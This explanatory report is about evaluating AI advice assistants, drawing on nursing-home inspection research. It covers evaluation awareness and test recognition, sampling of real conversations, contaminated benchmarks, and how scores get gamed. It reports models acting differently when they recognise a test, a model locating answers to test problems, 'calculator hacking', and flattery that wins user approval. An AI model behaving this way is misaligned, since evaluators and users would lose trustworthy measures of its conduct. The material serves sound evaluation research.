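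An evaluator can estimate, with little extra work, how many failures inspectors miss by giving the same transcripts to two inspectors who work separately. Suppose one finds 40 severe failures, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second inspector found half of the failures that the first did (20 of 40), so the second inspector's 30 are probably about half of all the severe failures, which puts the total at about 60. Together the inspectors found 50, so they probably missed about 10. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because both inspectors tend to miss subtle failures.

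Training reduces disagreement between graders. Before grading the 75 conversations, the clinicians in *PatientAgentBench* did three rounds of practice. They graded too generously at first and then too harshly, but by the last round only two major disagreements remained. If trained inspectors still disagree, the evaluator should find out why. They may be reading a vague criterion differently, and then someone should rewrite it. Or they may have different values. One physician may think the assistant should have urged the woman to keep taking her tablets, while another thinks it should have put her fear of falling first. In that case the evaluator should publish both grades, because averaging them would hide the difference.

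### Inspect again after the correction

A developer that receives a list of failures should have to state what it will change and by when, as nursing homes do. The inspectors need new conversations for the second visit, because a developer can easily fix the exact messages they cited. If the assistant failed severely in 5% of conversations about stopping a medicine, about 300 new ones without a failure would show that the rate is now below 1%. Nursing homes rarely improved on anything that inspectors hadn't cited, so inspectors should also test related situations, such as a user who wants to double a dose instead of stopping.

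## Keeping inspections unpredictable and tests unrecognised

Nursing home inspectors arrive unannounced, but managers can guess roughly when they will come. Federal law requires inspections at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi and colleagues examined what homes do between inspections, using payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and deaths of Medicare patients from 2013 to 2019.

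Chen and Dillender combined nurses' hours, weekend staffing, antipsychotic use and several other measures into a single index of effort. They found a brief staffing surge during inspections and a slower cycle in overall effort. Effort stays slightly raised for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check corrections, and then drops to its lowest level. From about week 35, effort rises along with the chance of a new inspection.

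Patients' survival follows the same curve over the inspection cycle, and each standard deviation of extra effort was associated with 5.4% fewer deaths. Outside the week of the inspection, effort varies by about 0.15 standard deviations, so a patient's risk of dying changes by less than 1%, but that adds up across 15,000 homes.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether sicker patients arriving in the slack weeks could have produced the same curve. They predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and the predictions hardly changed over the inspection cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles also raised their effort sooner, as one would expect if they were responding to the risk of inspection.

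### What random timing would add

Suppose a home's effort is the square root of the weekly risk of inspection. If the risk is 1 unit every week, effort is 1 all year. If the regulator instead carries out the same number of inspections in only half the weeks, the risk is 2 units in those weeks and 0 in the others. Effort is then √2, or about 1.41, for half the year and 0 for the rest, which averages about 0.71. Average effort falls because doubling the risk less than doubles the effort. If effort rose in proportion to risk, timing would make no difference.

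In the nursing home data, effort levels off in this way as the risk rises. Gandhi and colleagues modelled how homes weigh the cost of effort against the chance of a bad inspection, and used the model to simulate other inspection schedules. The table shows lives saved compared with having no inspections, and how much the regulator knows in an average week, where 100% would mean knowing every home's current quality exactly.

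| Schedule | Lives saved a year | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Random timing | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date, known in advance | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| Random timing, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Random timing saves 92 more lives a year (10%) without extra visits, about as many as 10% more inspections would save. The gain is smaller than in the square-root example, partly because changing staff levels quickly is expensive, so homes already spread their effort over more weeks than they would based on the risk alone. The model also assumes that homes would behave the same under any schedule in the weeks when inspectors may return.

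The drawback is that some homes would go a long time without a visit, so the regulator would have 2.7% less information on average. A regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timing.

These figures come from a simulation. A fully random schedule would break the law, which limits gaps between inspections to 15 months. If every home had the same small chance of inspection each week, averaging one every 53 weeks, about 29% of the gaps would exceed that limit. A 15-month limit with a 12-month average leaves little room to vary the timing, because for every home inspected again after three months, three others would have to wait the full 15. A regulator who wanted more randomness would need permission for longer gaps or money for more visits.

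### From predictable dates to recognisable tests

A developer can retrain an assistant or change its instructions after a test, though the model does not slacken on its own between inspections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Evaluators should therefore spread their checks at random over the year instead of testing once at release.

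The standard can stay public. Nursing homes can read the inspectors' manual of almost 900 pages, and only the inspection date is secret. An evaluator can likewise publish the rubric and keep the test cases and dates private. Rubric Dropout follows the same principle by leaving out a random part of each rubric during training.

Keeping inspection dates secret does not help if the assistant recognises the test itself. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It gives dangerous advice in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 4% of those it classifies as real. Its failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3% in the evaluation and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85% with real users, about three times as high.

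The gap of 2.55 percentage points is the difference in recognition (90% minus 5%, or 0.85) multiplied by the difference in behaviour (3 points). If either difference is zero, the test result is accurate. This happens when a model recognises every test but behaves the same everywhere, or when it would behave differently but can't tell when it is being tested.

### How researchers measure recognition

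The most common way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 13 benchmarks. Its main collection has 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a conversation, chosen from a list of 20 to suit that model. Some questions were direct, and others asked, for example, whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A conversation's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

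Li and colleagues summarise the scores as an *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest was its best at recognising tests, so later models may well be better still.

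Two choices in how researchers set up the measurement can distort such results and could reverse the ranking of two models. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using the same set for all of them lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. Scores also depended on which model had written the assistant's side of the real conversations. When six models judged one another's conversations, the writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude's the least test-like.

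Some models recognise only the layout of a test. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that the best of 37 open models reached an AUROC of 0.71 at recognising tests, compared with 0.82 for people. They then used prompts in which layout and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions. The best score fell to 0.62, and several models that had done well dropped to chance. Evaluators should care about recognition of both layout and purpose, since either could change behaviour, but layout is much easier to fix.

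A second method is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This can be badly misleading, because a model can mention tests less often while getting better at recognising them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it a test and a real conversation side by side, it picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

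Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions, then measured how far other prompts lay in the same direction. This measure separated tests from real prompts in all six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

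Counts of mentions also depend on how the answers are graded. Heidari and colleagues had a judge model grade answers from the trained versions of one model family, Olmo 3, for signs of awareness. On a scale from 0 to 3, about 3% to 6% of the answers scored above zero. When the judge graded the same answers on a scale from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% scored above zero.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

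*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different things. The evidence is mixed on whether AI assistants change their behaviour because they recognise a test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misconduct, received two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Its preliminary tests found nothing egregious, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, so it issued no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its testing for or against the model. The UK institute saw few such remarks from an early version of the same model, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the tests.

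According to Heidari and colleagues' summary, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on how the models behaved on benchmarks. This result is more reassuring, because if it were true in general, tests would be accurate however easily models recognised them.

Heidari and colleagues also cite three contrary results. In one study, reasoning about being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In another, such reasoning made models less likely to act covertly. In the third, researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored better on safety tests without mentioning tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment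 evaluation results.

The finding by Knecht and colleagues is about what models say, which does not reliably show what they recognise. If a model had already recognised the benchmark, adding a sentence that identifies it would change little. Apollo's decision is also limited evidence, because it shows only that Apollo could not rule out a difference in behaviour.

Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open models under different framings. With no added framing, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Perhaps these models become more careful whenever the stakes seem higher, not only when they expect to be graded. Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of recognition, behaviour and controllability across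 models, and found only one significant correlation out of 15. They conclude that an evaluator cannot judge how safe a model is in use from any single awareness score.

None of these experiments measured the quality of personal advice. An assistant might refuse harmful requests equally often in tests and in real use but flatter people less when the conversation looks like a test. It is safest for evaluators to make tests hard to recognise and also check whether the assistant behaves differently in tests than in real use.

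### Build tests from real conversations

Invented test cases are easy to spot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of its conversations with real ChatGPT users. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, made most of the tests recognisable. Private tests were as easy to recognise as published ones.

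Their alternative starts from conversations that users have already had with an earlier model. They pick one of the user's messages at random and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply, and a judge model grades it. For example, if a user told last year's assistant that her new tablets made her dizzy, the evaluator can see how this year's assistant would reply to the same message, with the same conversation before it. GPT-5.2 took these simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

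The method is good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds, including forbidden content and deceiving users about what the model had done. When the frequency of one changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, cover only some of the 20 kinds. On those, the usual tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time and the simulation 92%.

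Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no more accurate overall. Many rates had barely changed, so assuming no change was often nearly right.

This approach tests one reply at a time, so it can't show an evaluator of personal advice whether an assistant that asks a good question then uses the answer. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were counting misbehaviour rather than judging how a consultation develops. The simulation will also miss very rare failures, as any random sample does.

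Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they could still tell which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. But an evaluator should check that borrowed conversations look natural to the model under test. Li and colleagues found that conversations kept traces of the model that first wrote them even after another model rewrote the last nine messages.

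Simulated users are still useful as an early screen. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer service assistants on batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take under ten minutes. The screen caught failures, such as broken calls to other software, before they reached customers. Nubank then decides whether to deploy based on what happens with real customers.

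### Sample live use and protect the users

Inspecting a random sample of real conversations removes the problem of recognisable tests, because inspectors choose the conversations after they have ended and nothing in them marks them as tests. It also makes every conversation equally likely to be inspected, just as random timing makes an inspection equally likely at any time of year.

The difficulty with using real conversations is privacy, so Williams and colleagues used only those from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business customers, and software removed account details and identifying information before anyone used the data. Models did the grading, and the published results contain only overall rates.

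Removing names does not always make a personal conversation anonymous. A woman's age, the tablets she takes, the grandchild she looks after and the name of her village may identify her to anyone who lives there. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having a judge model read the full sample inside the developer's systems. People then read only a small number of conversations, after software has removed or altered identifying details. They still need enough of the original to judge the advice, so somebody has to check that these edits haven't changed what good advice would be.

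Asking for consent protects users but can bias the sample. Suppose 60% of users allow their conversations to be used, and the assistant fails badly in 1% of those conversations and in 3% of everyone else's. The failure rate in the sample is 1%, but the true rate is 1.8%. This could easily happen if people turn off sharing before asking about an affair or a frightening symptom. If the developer can count conversations by topic without anyone reading them, the evaluator can weight each topic by its share of all conversations. That corrects for differences between topics, but not for differences between users who consent and users who don't when they ask about the same topic.

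An evaluator without access to the developer's records can recruit people who would use the assistant anyway and ask them to share their conversations afterwards. If the evaluator chooses which conversations to request only after they have taken place, it is harder for participants to share only the ones they are proud of.

### Compare tested with deployed behaviour

The most direct check is to measure the same thing before and after release. The evaluator grades the test replies and a random sample of live conversations using the same instructions, then compares the failure rates. Suppose 20 of 100,000 replies fail in the test and 50 of 100,000 fail in live use. The difference of 30 is about 3.6 times its standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

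Test recognition is only one of several remaining sources of error in predicting a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations that its own users had started since its release. The model and the conversations were the same as in live use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. Most of the large errors came from this difference, and without them the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live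 product's. The same comparison would also show a difference if a model behaved better because it recognised an artificial environment as a test, so an evaluator who finds a difference should also check whether the model recognised the test.

The test must use the settings that users get. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved no worse after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The test questions were about seeking resources, accepting oversight and refusing harmful requests, and the result comes from a single small model. Still, a developer that tests an assistant with reasoning on and then shortens the reasoning to save money has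 tested different settings from the ones its users get.

Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is noise. A judge model that is too lenient distorts before-and-after comparisons less, because its leniency affects both sides, but it can still miss a change that involves only behaviour it fails to detect.

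### Retire tests before models learn them

Published tests end up in the training text of later models. Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes recalled details of a well-known safety experiment when a prompt had the same format. It referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in the experiment, although the prompt did not mention them. It did not follow these instructions, whereas an early version of Opus 4 sometimes had, but the details it recalled still affected its answers. Heidari and colleagues cite another incident, in which Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and found the answers for 2 of 1,266 problems.

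An evaluator therefore has to replace test cases regularly, but a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, and then nobody can compare this year's score with last year's. One solution is to write 800 cases at once and split them at random into two halves of about equal difficulty. The evaluator uses one half and keeps the other sealed. If an assistant later scores 85% on the used half and 78% on the sealed one, the gap of 7 points is about 2.6 times its standard deviation of 2.7 points. That is good evidence that the assistant, or somebody training it, has learned the used cases, and the evaluator should retire them.

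The sealed half becomes the next test, and the evaluator writes a new sealed reserve. The same version of the assistant should take both for one round so that the evaluator can measure how much harder or easier the new cases are. Each comparison exposes the sealed cases to the developer's systems, so the evaluator should run comparisons rarely and have the developer agree not to keep the conversations or train on them.

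A model can recognise a test by its format even when the cases are new. GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's private tests almost every time, so models would probably recognise a new set of tidy, exam-like questions about blood-pressure tablets as easily as the old one. The replacements should come from recent conversations with real users, which also reflect new drugs, new financial products and new ways of asking for help.

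## Combining the signals and reading their disagreements

An evaluator who has followed up with users, inspected transcripts and run a survey will often find that the three sets of results disagree. Each signal can reveal things the other two can't, and each tends to be gamed in a different way.

| | Outcomes | Inspection | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | What happened to users afterwards | What the assistant said, did and left out, including harm to other people | What users wanted and what they understood |
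| Delay | Weeks to a year | Hours with a judge model, weeks with clinicians | Seconds for a rating, weeks for a later survey |
| Cost | High: thousands of people to follow, plus a comparison group | Moderate: expert time, less with a judge model | Low for ratings, moderate for a random survey |
| Commonest gaming | Turning away hard cases | Stock phrases that meet the criteria | Flattery |
| How the gaming shows | Referrals rise, and results worsen once everyone who asked is counted | Experts working without the rubric see no improvement | Approval rises but inspectors' grades don't, and users are less pleased weeks later |

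A false improvement in one signal will therefore often not appear in the others. Adding the three into a single score hides the disagreement, but buyers and regulators usually want one. CMS has published a single score for American nursing homes since 2008.

### How CMS combines three ratings into one

CMS rates each nursing home separately on inspections, staffing and quality measures. In CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), the overall rating starts from the inspection stars. A home gains a star for a five-star staffing rating and loses one for a one-star staffing rating, and the same applies to quality measures. The total must stay between one and five. If a home has one star for inspections, its overall rating can't exceed two.

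| Inspections | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

CMS says the cap exists because the other two ratings should not greatly outweigh what trained inspectors found on site, which may include very serious problems.

In the system's early years, homes reported their own staffing and quality measures. Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system* points out that an average home could therefore rise from three stars to five through self-reported data alone. The share of homes with five stars overall grew from 11% in 2009 to 25% in 2013, and inflated self-reports probably caused some of that growth.

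That route is now narrower. CMS calculates staffing ratings from payroll data, and since July 2022 a home has needed five stars for staffing, rather than four, to gain a star. Under the 2023 rules, about 41% of the available points for quality measures came from insurance claims and the rest from homes' own assessments. In a review of the ratings as a whole, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS was still considering how far to extend its audits of these assessments. The rule for combining the ratings seems to be unchanged, since AHCA/NCAL's notice on the July 2026 update and the accounting firm Plante Moran's *CMS updates Five-Star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) mention only higher thresholds for the quality-measure stars.

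Under this rule, only the highest and lowest ratings for staffing and quality measures affect the total. A home that improves from two stars to four on quality measures gains nothing overall, while one that improves from four to five gains a star. Homes just below a threshold therefore have the most to gain from a small exaggeration. Falsifying a single measure does little for other homes. In 2023, a home that hid all its falls could gain at most 80 of the 2,300 points for quality measures, while the four-star band was 180 points wide.

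The cap also depends on how a home compares with others in its state, because the worst 20% in each state always get one star for inspections. According to CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 100 penalty points in August 2026 would have had one star in Alabama and three in Illinois. This makes some sense for nursing homes, because states inspect differently. For AI assistants, a relative minimum would fail the worst fifth even if all were safe, and pass the rest even if all were dangerous. CMS also limits any home with a warning icon for abuse to two stars for inspections, regardless of how other homes do.

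### Averaging the scores or requiring a minimum

Suppose an evaluator scores two assistants from 0 to 100 on each signal.

| | Outcomes | Inspection | Users | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50 | 55 | 95 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Assistant B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

A has the higher average because its 30-point lead with users outweighs trailing by 15 points on outcomes and 10 on inspection. If A earned the 95 by flattering people, averaging rewards flattery. Ranking the assistants by their lowest score puts B first, and A's developer can't change this by pleasing users even more.

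A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. It gives A 63.9 and B 65, because a very high score makes up for low ones less than it does in an ordinary average. A high score can still decide the ranking, though. If users gave A 100 instead of 95, A would overtake B again.

Ranking by the lowest score also has a flaw, because it encourages developers to raise whichever score is lowest, and that helps only if the score is hard to game. Suppose assistant C scores 80 on outcomes and 80 on inspection, but 60 with users because it tells people things about their quarrels that they would rather not hear. It ranks below B even though it does more good, and its developer could gain most by making it more flattering.

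The scores also have to be comparable. If users give nearly every assistant between 80 and 98, and outcome scores range from 40 to 60, the lowest score will always be the outcome score and the other two signals will have no influence. The evaluator can avoid this by setting a separate minimum acceptable score for each signal.

For an assistant that gives personal advice, the most defensible rule is to set firm minimums for outcomes and inspection and a much lower one for user reports. The evaluator can then use outcomes and inspection to compare the assistants that meet all three minimums. The evaluator should publish all three results beside any overall verdict. CMS does this for nursing homes and also cautions families that no rating can cover everything that matters to a particular person.

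### What a minimum costs when scores are noisy

Averaging the signals reduces random error because high and low errors partly cancel, whereas taking the minimum increases its effect because one unlucky result is enough for an assistant to fail.

Suppose each of B's three scores has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the minimum is 60 on every signal. B's true score of 65 is one standard deviation above the minimum, so it passes each test 84% of the time. It passes all three only about 60% of the time (0.84³), so a good assistant would fail four times in ten. With six signals, it would fail almost two times in three.

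The evaluator can lower the minimum or measure more precisely. Halving the error takes about four times as many users or transcripts.

| Standard deviation of the error | Minimum | B passes | A passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 55 | 93% | 8% |
| 2.5 | 60 | 93% | almost never |
| 2.5 | 55 | almost always | 1% |

Noise also makes ranking by the lowest score unfair to small developers, because it pulls the lowest score down more when fewer users are measured. With an error of 5 points, the lowest of B's three measured scores will average about 61. An equally good assistant with a quarter as many users in the study has an error of 10 points, so its lowest score will average 56.5.

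Another option is to fail an assistant only when its score is clearly below the minimum. With an error of 5 points and a minimum of 60, a score under about 52 would be clearly below it at the usual 95% level. B would then fail only about 1% of the time, but A would avoid failing 27% of the time. This may be acceptable for conduct that merely annoys people. For severe harm, the developer should have to show that the assistant is clearly above the minimum. When a score is neither clearly above nor clearly below the minimum, evaluators should take more measurements before deciding.

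CMS (2025) accepted more noise in return for newer information when it dropped the oldest of the three routine inspections used for each home's inspection rating. The latest inspection and the past year's complaints now carry 75% of the weight, and older findings carry 25%, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people. The previous weights, from newest to oldest, were one-half, one-third and one-sixth. If the errors in successive inspections are independent and equally large, the new weights increase the random error in the rating by about 27%. The rating will reflect a home's improvement sooner, but a single bad week will also affect it more.

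### Check that the disagreement is real

Before looking for a cause, the evaluator should check whether the signals disagree by more than chance would explain. Suppose user approval rises from 80% to 88% between two versions of an assistant, while the share of conversations that pass inspection drops from 82% to 79%. Each figure is based on 400 conversations. The 3-point drop is about one standard deviation and could easily be noise, but the gap between the two signals has changed by 11 points, which is 2.9 standard deviations. The evaluator can't say that conduct got worse, but can say that approval and conduct have diverged.

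The signals should also cover the same conversations wherever possible. If the survey mostly reached people who had asked about recipes and the inspectors read conversations about medicines, the results would differ even for a perfect assistant. When conversations have both kinds of result, the evaluator can find and read those that users liked but inspectors failed.

Three patterns deserve particular attention. Each has a worrying explanation and an innocent one.

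| Pattern | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are pleased, inspectors aren't | Flattery | The standard omits something users reasonably want | Present the same facts from the other side and see whether the verdict changes |
| Inspections are good, outcomes are flat | The criteria are irrelevant, or users can't apply the advice | The study was too small or too short | Calculate the benefit to expect, and follow the advice from reply to action |
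| A rewarded score climbs, a held-out one doesn't | Gaming | The held-out measure is insensitive or covers different conduct | Have new graders read the replies that gained points, and try the held-out measure on a version known to be better |

### Users are pleased but inspectors are not

When users rate replies highly but inspectors rate them poorly, flattery is the obvious explanation, because people give flattering replies more thumbs-up. The inspectors' rubric may also be wrong. For example, it might reward keeping a woman with dizziness on her tablets when she cares more about staying steady on her feet.

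An evaluator can describe the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each partner's side, without changing the facts. If the assistant tells each partner that they are plainly in the right, at least one verdict is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which. If this happens in 80 of 200 quarrels, the assistant is often siding with whoever is writing. For medical questions, the evaluator can keep the symptoms and drug the same and change only whether the user hopes to stop or continue taking it. The advice may be worded differently, but its substance should stay the same.

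If the verdicts stay the same and the inspectors still object, the dispute is probably about the standard. However, an assistant that never commits itself will also pass this check, because it will give both partners the same vague answer.

A similar disagreement occurred at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that tested AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes and suggests corrections. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that 7.9% of patients who had received medicines a physician considered inappropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers think patients were responding to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. If Penda had treated patients' loyalty as a sign of quality, it would have rewarded inappropriate prescriptions.

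The innocent explanation is that patients who got the right medicines were sicker, and so more likely to need further care. The researchers made this comparison only after the study and had not assigned prescriptions at random. Comparing patients with the same complaint and severity would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Inspections are good but outcomes are flat

The main results from Penda show the second pattern. In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Most were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and an internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool.

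| Who judged | What they judged | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Notes from a sample of visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| GPT-4.1, as a judge model | Notes from all visits | 19% fewer diagnostic errors, 22% fewer treatment errors |
| Clinicians with the tool | The care they gave | All 36 who replied said it had improved |
| Patients, by phone after eight days | How they felt | 3.8% were no better, against 4.3% without the tool |

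The difference in patient outcomes was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data, so the results do not show that the tool had no effect on their health. The share of patients who were no better was about 12% lower with the tool, and treatment errors fell by almost the same proportion. The data are about as consistent with the reduction in errors carrying over fully to patients' health as they are with no benefit.

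*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same chain, with far more complete follow-up. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. But treatment failures within 14 days did not differ significantly, and neither did satisfaction among the 826 patients surveyed. The patients never saw the tool and did not know whether their clinician had it, so the similar satisfaction scores mainly show that patients did not notice the improvement the physicians found.

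The innocent explanation is that the trial was too small, and an evaluator can test this by working out how large a benefit to expect. Suppose every treatment failure comes from a treatment error, and the tool prevents 13% of errors. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop requires at least 43,000 patients in each group, and the trial had about 4,700. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was unlikely if errors fell by only 13%. We would therefore expect a flat outcome even if the physicians were right.

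That doesn't rule out the other two explanations, and the trial contains evidence for both. One is that clinicians may not have applied the advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and judged 92% of its advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. People can evidently approve of advice without acting on it, since 94.5% of the ratings clinicians gave the tool's messages in the earlier study, where managers had coached them to use it, were thumbs-up.

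The criteria may also have rewarded good notes more than good care. In both studies the physicians judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. In the first study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and errors fell most in history-taking (32%), where a more complete note is easiest to mistake for a more thorough consultation. The trial also checked specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics and whether adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. None improved detectably, but the groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients, so the trial could have missed a real improvement.

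An evaluator could distinguish better notes from better care by recording a sample of consultations, with patients' consent, and having physicians grade the recordings instead of the notes. An assistant's transcript already serves as the recording, but unused advice is a bigger problem for assistants, so the evaluator should ask a sample of users what the assistant told them, what they did about it and what happened next. If 90% of replies told users with dizziness to ring a pharmacist, but 60% of users remember this and 20% rang, most of the benefit was lost after the reply, and changing the rubric to demand more warnings won't recover it.

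Advice can also be sound, understood and followed without helping. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, most people followed the advice and were no better off weeks later. When advice meets all three conditions but a large enough study still finds no benefit, the most likely problem is the criteria used to judge the advice.

### A rewarded score climbs but a held-out one does not

Penda also rewarded clinicians for scoring well on a measure. Its managers tracked how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, told clinicians how they ranked among colleagues, and praised those who did well. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts.

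Clinicians could have achieved this by rewording their notes until the alert went away. The physicians' grades served as a held-out measure, since nobody at Penda was rewarded for them. By those grades, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, before the coaching and rankings began, but that difference could have been chance. Afterwards they were 12.7% lower, which is good evidence that the clinicians weren't merely silencing alerts.

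It improved much less than the rewarded score, but that alone need not mean gaming. Red alerts are an imperfect sign of error, and resolving one can prevent an error only if there was an error to prevent. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green light.

Grades from GPT-4.1, used as a judge model, showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, while the physicians' grades showed 13%. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that Goodhart's law may apply. Clinicians had adjusted their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, and another may have graded those notes favorably because it used similar criteria. For history-taking, GPT-4.1's grades were within one point of a physician's 87% of the time, while two physicians' grades were that close 78% of the time.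 Close agreement with experts on individual cases therefore doesn't guarantee the same estimate of how much a tool helps.

But random mistakes by the physicians could also explain the gap. Suppose treatment errors really fell from 40% of visits to 32%, a reduction of 20%, and physicians misjudged a random 15% of visits in each group. They would report errors in 43% and 37% of visits, a reduction of only 13%. This explanation is plausible because physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. A judge model from another company could help test it, as could a second group of physicians who discuss each case until they agree. If the second group finds a reduction near 20%, GPT-4.1's estimate was right, but if it finds one near 13%, GPT-4.1 was probably responding to the style of the notes.

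The equivalent check for an assistant in training is the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited points that outside graders reject. A high rate means the score is rising because of the judge's mistakes. If the rate is low, the gains may be real and the held-out measure may cover something else. For example, a rubric on drug side effects can show real progress that a held-out survey about relationship advice would miss.

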